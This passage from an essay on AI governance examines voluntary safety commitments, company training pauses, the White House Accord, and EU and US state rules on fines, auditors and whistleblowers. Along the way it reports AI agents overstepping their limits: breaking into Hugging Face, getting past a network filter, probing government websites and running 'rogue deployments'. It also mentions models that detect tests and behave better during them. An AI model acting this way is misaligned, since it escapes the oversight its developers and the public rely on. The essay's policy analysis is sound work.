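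In place of the pause, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. In May, METR published a review of one part of Anthropic's February risk report, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May and published a marked-up comparison each time. Outsiders can therefore see what has changed, which Stelling and colleagues found difficult with other revisions, but they cannot prevent the changes.

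Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit. In Gan's model, rivals respond only partially when one company slows down alone, and if the most careful developer drops back, less careful ones may take its customers. But a company that cared only about market share would make the same argument, so Anthropic's conduct since then is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gave.

### The pauses of 2026

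In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they could legally have continued. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

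OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use involving software tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

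These decisions look more impressive than a written policy because they delayed products in a very competitive market. OpenAI's second pause came in the same week that Anthropic, a close rival, launched Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September). This counts somewhat against the claim that competition prevents a company from holding back alone.

However, two weeks is only about a fortieth of the time that even racing companies take in Gan's model. The pauses mostly followed incidents, whereas Anthropic's old promise was to stop before anything went wrong. A company that cared only about profit might also halt training if its agents kept breaking into other people's computers, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers.

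OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is better evidence of restraint, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. But it also had a commercial reason, since businesses have little use for an agent that ignores its limits. OpenAI would have made the same decision whether it was protecting the public, its customers or its brand.

A training pause is also hard to verify from outside. The public learned of these pauses mainly from the companies' own statements, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust those statements. In *Racing to Ruin*, this kind of uncertainty keeps both firms from stopping.

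### Outsiders inside the companies

Developers can make such claims believable by letting outsiders watch. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to embed evaluators from outside organisations, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whatever others did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

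Coordinating the pace of AI development may be legally harder. The law firm Crowell & Moring's October briefing, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies had coordinated to "pace" it. Antitrust law also limited what the chemical industry could do to members that ignored Responsible Care.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, though not to make them very robust. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

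METR reached an unwelcome conclusion and published it, which is evidence in favour of voluntary access. But the report came out in May, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so whatever OpenAI did in response to the warning was not enough.

There is less to report about the September pledges. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessments, from August to October 2026, but that round began before the pledges, so it does not fulfil them. METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic and dated its report the day of the launch, but evaluating one model is a much smaller task than observing from inside a company how it trains and uses all its models.

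METR also depends on the companies it evaluates. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A company could withdraw this help after a harsh report, though the help is not the same as a fee for a favourable one, which is roughly what the factories in Gujarat paid for. Embedded evaluators may also become reluctant to embarrass colleagues they have worked beside for years. Companies could reduce both risks by letting someone else choose and rotate the evaluators, and by giving evaluators the right to publish without permission.

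### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of text followed by signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

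The accord has four layers of control but originally had no timetable for them. CNA reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. The table combines the layers and the dates.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and keep them from gaining unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
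| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| **External auditor or evaluator** | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that promises be specific, suited to the companies making them, and publicly verifiable. Anyone will be able to check whether a company announced a process and named an auditor on time. Checking whether the controls are any good will be much harder, and a company could meet every deadline without becoming safer.

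The auditor is the accord's weakest point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the Gujarat trial supports her concern, and the accord lets developers choose their own auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also prescribes no common testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

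The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may never see the findings. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also kept its grades secret, but an insurer and a regulator backed it. A company that breaks the accord faces no comparable consequence. Crowell & Moring note that the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its measures into law.

The accord also refers to companies that deploy frontier models, meaning those that use them. Only six companies signed, and there are far more deployers than developers. If an airline or a hospital gives an AI agent too much freedom, the developer's board committee may hear about it too late or not at all.

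### Virtue, reputation or fear of regulation

A company may hold back because its leaders believe it is right, because it wants to look responsible, or because it hopes to avoid new laws. The motive affects how long good conduct will last. New owners or a new chief executive can bring different convictions. Concern for reputation does little to improve conduct the public never sees, and fear of regulation fades when a government loses interest.

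Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is probably the best evidence of an AI developer acting from conviction. In April 2026 the company released the model only to a small group of trusted organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the US government blocked its release to foreigners in June and lifted the ban later that month. Anthropic had therefore given up sales about two months before the ban. But criminals could have used a widely available Mythos to do great damage, and Anthropic would have taken much of the blame, so a company worried about its reputation or lawsuits might have done the same.

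The weakened promises to pause suggest that reputation is a fairly mild constraint. Anthropic drew considerable criticism for version 3.0 and still came first in the July index. Once all four leading American developers had loosened the same promise, a customer who cared about it had no obvious alternative among them. Hume saw the same problem in political parties, where members stop worrying about their honour when everyone on their side behaves alike.

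The evidence for fear of regulation as an explanation is mixed. The June ban showed that the US government could stop a release almost at once, and by October several states had passed AI safety laws and Congress was considering one, so companies had good reason to look responsible. Anthropic also cited weak regulation when it dropped its promise, as this explanation would predict. However, a company that sincerely wanted to be careful but could not do so alone would have said the same. Mistral is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places, yet it finished last in the index. But Mistral is only one company, and it objected that the index does not suit its open models, which anyone can download and modify.

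Conduct that outsiders rarely see would best show whether a company's convictions are real. A company that cares about safety should be as careful with models it uses only internally as with those it sells, while one that cares mainly about appearances can be less careful with the internal ones. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely. An embedded evaluator could make unannounced checks on how a company handles its internal models and compare the results with its public claims, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's auditors.

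Researchers could test whether companies are motivated by fear of regulation by tracking what they do when a bill fails, or when a law takes effect for only some developers. If fear is the main motive, safety spending should fall soon after the threat passes, and fall most at the companies the law would have covered. The accord's first deadlines are a small test of the same kind, because a company that misses them has little to fear from an administration that prefers self-policing. A company that meets them may still be protecting its reputation, so its choice of auditor will be better evidence of its motives than when it hires one.

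The most direct evidence would be records of how companies made these decisions, such as the minutes of the meeting where OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Such records sometimes become public through lawsuits or through employees who are free to talk. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A developer that wanted outsiders to believe in its good intentions could start by releasing its staff from such agreements.

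## Laws, fines and auditors for AI developers and deployers

By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had turned some of the AI companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Most of these laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so they are best judged by their design. The most important features are who can see a breach, who pays those people, what penalty follows and who makes the enforcer act. The table summarizes these features for the main rules.

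| | Who can see a breach | Who pays them | Largest penalty | Who checks the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (general-purpose models) | The European Commission's AI Office | The EU budget | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million; loss of the EU market | EU courts |
| **California's SB 53** | The developer, which must report incidents, and its employees | The developer | $1 million per violation | Courts, and voters, who elect the attorney general |
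| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | Registered auditors | The company that hires them | None for the company; an auditor can lose its registration | Courts and the state legislature |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | A new state office, using developers' reports and tips from the public | Developers, through a compulsory charge | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Courts, and voters, who elect the attorney general |
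| **Federal consumer law** | The Federal Trade Commission | The federal budget | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Courts, Congress and the president |

### What the enforcers can see

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine the companies that provide them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

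The AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. ITHome's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* reports that the Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, which may not start until January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

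The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can act only after the company's safeguards have failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader reading, in which the incidents show that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research.

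New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the current guidance is to submit one every quarter. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

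The public can also report suspected incidents, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which made its first full-time appointment only in September 2026. Developers write their own quarterly summaries, so these will be useful mainly if DIGIT has staff who can tell what is missing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires incident reports but allows 15 days for most, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

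The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it subpoenaed both companies in October 2026. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants marketing material as well as records of incidents and safeguards. If a company advertised a precaution it did not take, the FTC could treat this as deception, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable. Companies may respond by promising less. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

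Most of the EU's duties on deployers have not yet taken effect. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to follow the developer's instructions, have trained staff oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. New York's law does not cover a business that merely buys an AI application.

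Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to 7 per cent of turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. Complaints suit this offence because the victims often find out about it, whereas a patient is much less likely to discover that a hospital has stopped checking its AI system's advice.

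### Eleven days' turnover

A fine deters a self-interested company if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is at least as large as the gain from the breach. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of a year's worldwide turnover (total sales), or about 11 days' turnover. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is instead €15 million, which is larger. The table shows the largest gain that the 3 per cent fine could deter.

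| Chance of paying the maximum fine | Largest gain deterred, measured in turnover |
|---|---|
| Certain | 11 days |
| 1 in 2 | 5.5 days |
| 1 in 5 | 2.2 days |
| 1 in 10 | 26 hours |

The maximum fine is heavier than "eleven days" of turnover suggests, because a company that keeps a tenth of its sales as profit needs about 110 days to earn enough profit to pay it. A company that makes a loss has to pay it from its reserves or its investors' money. But the company's gain from a breach is also smaller than the extra sales the breach brings, because those sales have costs.

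Suppose a developer has sales of $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year, and faces a maximum fine of about $1.1 billion. If it skips a required risk assessment, it can release a model 30 days early and raise its sales by a fifth during that time. That brings in an extra $600 million, of which $300 million is profit. The fine deters the breach if the developer thinks its chance of paying is about 27 per cent or more. But if the early release also wins loyal customers who will bring in another $2 billion of profit, the fine is too small to deter the developer even if it is sure to pay. A race for customers, or for a decisive technical lead, can easily produce gains of this kind.

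The state penalties are tiny by comparison. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation equals 43 minutes of this developer's turnover. The law also sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for certain filing failures, or $365,000 for a full year. These penalties may still matter if the developer loses customers because of the publicity, or if prosecutors can count many violations.

Losing access to a market can cost a developer much more than a fine. If the EU provides a fifth of the developer's sales, a ban costs it $20 million in sales and $10 million in profit each day, and the lost profit exceeds the maximum fine after about 110 days. The ban also stops the developer from profiting further from the breach in that market, and customers who switch to a rival may not come back. Volkswagen withstood more than a year of questions, then confessed when it was threatened with losing access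 to a market.

A company may doubt that the Commission would carry out a ban, because European businesses and hospitals that relied on the model would suddenly lose it. Bloomberg also notes that the probes could increase tension with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A narrower threat might be easier to believe, such as blocking the developer's next model but leaving existing ones on sale.

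### Auditors whom the developer hires

California has passed laws to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and from 2029 only registered auditors may assess the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they have the expertise to assess AI risks.

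Under the rules described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not review their own earlier work or have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited activity at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's scope and limitations, and they must keep their records for at least ten years. The legislature's summary of AB 1405, which CalMatters reproduces, adds that auditors may not seek a job with the company during an audit.

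Gujarat's original scheme had similar safeguards, but it still failed because the factories chose and paid the auditors. California's rules cover conflicts of interest in more detail, but they still let developers choose and pay their auditors. They do not require an audit, so a developer that wants one can look for a lenient firm. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. How much those audits achieve will depend heavily on who selects the auditor.

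SB 813 could make a lenient auditor more valuable to a company. If somebody sues the company over harm from its model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a favourable report might save it a great deal in damages. The ten-year rule discourages leniency, because a court could compare the auditor's records with what later went wrong.

New York comes closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Developers do not hire the centre, though its independence will also depend on its donors. Developers must pay the state a charge even if they dislike DIGIT's findings.

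A regulator could apply the whole Gujarat design to AI, with developers paying into the common fund and a second team repeating some of the auditors' tests. Repeating a test should be easier with AI than with air pollution, because smoke disperses but a developer can store an exact copy of a model. The second team would need proof that it had received the same model the auditors tested.

Auditing AI models involves three difficulties that Gujarat did not have. First, a model may detect a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), a report by more than 100 contributors, treats this as a research priority and calls for evaluations that still work on such models. Second, few organisations can test frontier models well, so choosing among them at random may not provide much variety. Third, developers change their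 models often, so an audit can soon be out of date. Desai cites a new service that repeats its tests of AI agents every quarter.

California may go further. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered his officials to study whether to place verifiers inside frontier developers and whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for their models, with recommendations due by 16 November. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which covers models above the same 10²⁶ threshold as New York's law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

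### Employees, victims and insurers

Employees can often see what a company hides from its auditors. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may be the only person willing to reveal that a test result was false. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious risks and report a danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

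The law protects these employees but does not reward them. An employee who reports a breach may damage her career while everyone benefits, so this is another case of second-order free riding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission addresses this by paying informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. The same share of a $3 million penalty in New York would be at most $900,000, which may be less than a senior researcher stands to lose in company shares. A tenth of the EU's maximum fine in the example would be about $110 million. Rewards of that size might also attract false accusations, so enforcers would need a way to check them.

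Lawsuits give the victims of a breach a reason to expose it. Private parties cannot sue over violations of New York's law, but they keep their other legal claims. Governments can also sue under older laws. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of violating consumer protection laws.

Shavell showed that liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Under New York's law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold would need almost two years' revenue to pay for $1 billion in damage, and the harm could be far larger.

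An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to watch its clients, as the nuclear operators' mutual insurer does. AI is harder to insure, because there are few past claims to guide prices and a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of clients at once. Under American nuclear law, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, all the operators must contribute to a shared pool, up to a limit. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to watch one another, but it would also give them all a reason to play down an accident.

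### Counting chips

An agreement between rival states would need something inspectors could measure, and computing power is the leading candidate. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations without inspection. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 30,000 of them could reach the limit in about 96 days. A state with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so they are harder to hide than a biological laboratory.

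In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots matched the training the developer had declared. They would also trace chips from the factory, so that no state could secretly collect a large number of them.

The limit would weaken as training methods improved. If developers learned to produce the same model with a tenth of the operations, the 1,000 hidden chips could train it in under ten months. Inspections might also reveal too much, as weapons inspections can. Checking snapshots could expose a state's most valuable research. Counting chips reveals little about a model, but it cannot show what the chips are doing.

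American export controls show some of the practical problems. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. But an inspector who knows where a chip is may still not know who is using it. Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries until the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026. Export controls also apply to buyers who never agreed to them, whereas a treaty would give both sides some reason to help the inspectors.

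### Harm that comes before the fine

A fine cannot undo a pandemic or recall a model that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues warn that once a developer releases a model's weights, the risks spread across borders and cannot be reversed. They estimate that models with downloadable weights lag the most capable closed models by 3 to 12 months.

The limit that Shavell described also leads companies to accept too much risk of such harms. Suppose releasing a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it counts only $100 million of the expected harm and will release the model for any larger gain, even if courts are certain to hold it responsible.

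For harms of this kind, the enforcer needs the power to stop a release or require safeguards beforehand, because penalties afterwards are not enough. The Commission's power to evaluate models and restrict their sale can serve this purpose if the Commission uses it early. In the United States, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The drawback of such powers is that officials will sometimes delay a safe and useful model.

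### Enforcers who know less

Officials may also make the wrong decision because the company knows far more about its model than they do. The AI Office has a panel of outside scientists and can require companies to answer its questions. New York's law partly avoids this problem by penalising large developers that do not follow their own published safety frameworks. Officials then need to check only whether a company did what it promised.

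This approach encourages companies to write frameworks that are easy to comply with, and many of the voluntary policies were already too vague to violate. New York requires developers to publish and justify important changes within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A regulator could also set minimum standards, but it would then need the knowledge that this approach was meant to make unnecessary.

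Even a well-informed enforcer may come to serve the industry. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. OpenAI's support for California's audit laws does not prove that the legislators were serving the company. A developer might support an audit law because it wants its competitors to be safer, because it can afford audits more easily than they can, or because it expects a stricter law otherwise.

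An investigation into chip exports shows how hard it is to recognise regulatory capture. Lau and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and it added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies in November 2026. An outsider cannot tell from these facts whether Nvidia influenced the investigation.

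### Governments that want to win

Governments may be reluctant to restrain companies that they hope will win an AI race. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a federal task force whose sole purpose is to challenge state AI laws. The administration argues for a single national standard that burdens companies as little as possible.

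Courts can correct an enforcer that goes too far, but they seldom force a reluctant one to act. Several enforcers protect better against neglect. A developer that persuaded the federal government to leave it alone would still face the European Commission and state attorneys general, who can win votes by taking on an unpopular company. This is Madison's remedy of setting one ambition against another. But officials who want votes may prefer cases that attract attention to those that prevent the most harm.

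The FRONTIER Act will partly determine how many American enforcers remain. The version introduced in July 2026 would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to this, but Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves the proposal's chances in the House.

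### The cost for smaller companies

Following several sets of rules costs more than following one. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of certain states. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but less than 0.03 per cent for the developer in the earlier example. Costly rules could therefore protect the largest developers from competition.

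Lawmakers have tried to limit this effect. New York reserves its heavier duties for large developers, and SB 813 allows audits done under similar rules to count in California if they cover the same requirements. Some differences between states are also less burdensome than they look, since a company that can report an incident within 72 hours can meet California's 15-day deadline. Conflicting definitions and duties are harder to reconcile.

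Exempting small companies is risky because a company with little revenue can still release a harmful model. It may also have too few assets for a fine or a lawsuit to deter it. Lawmakers could base safety duties on what a model can do, so that small and large developers face the same tests, and pay for small developers' audits from a fund to which larger developers contribute more.
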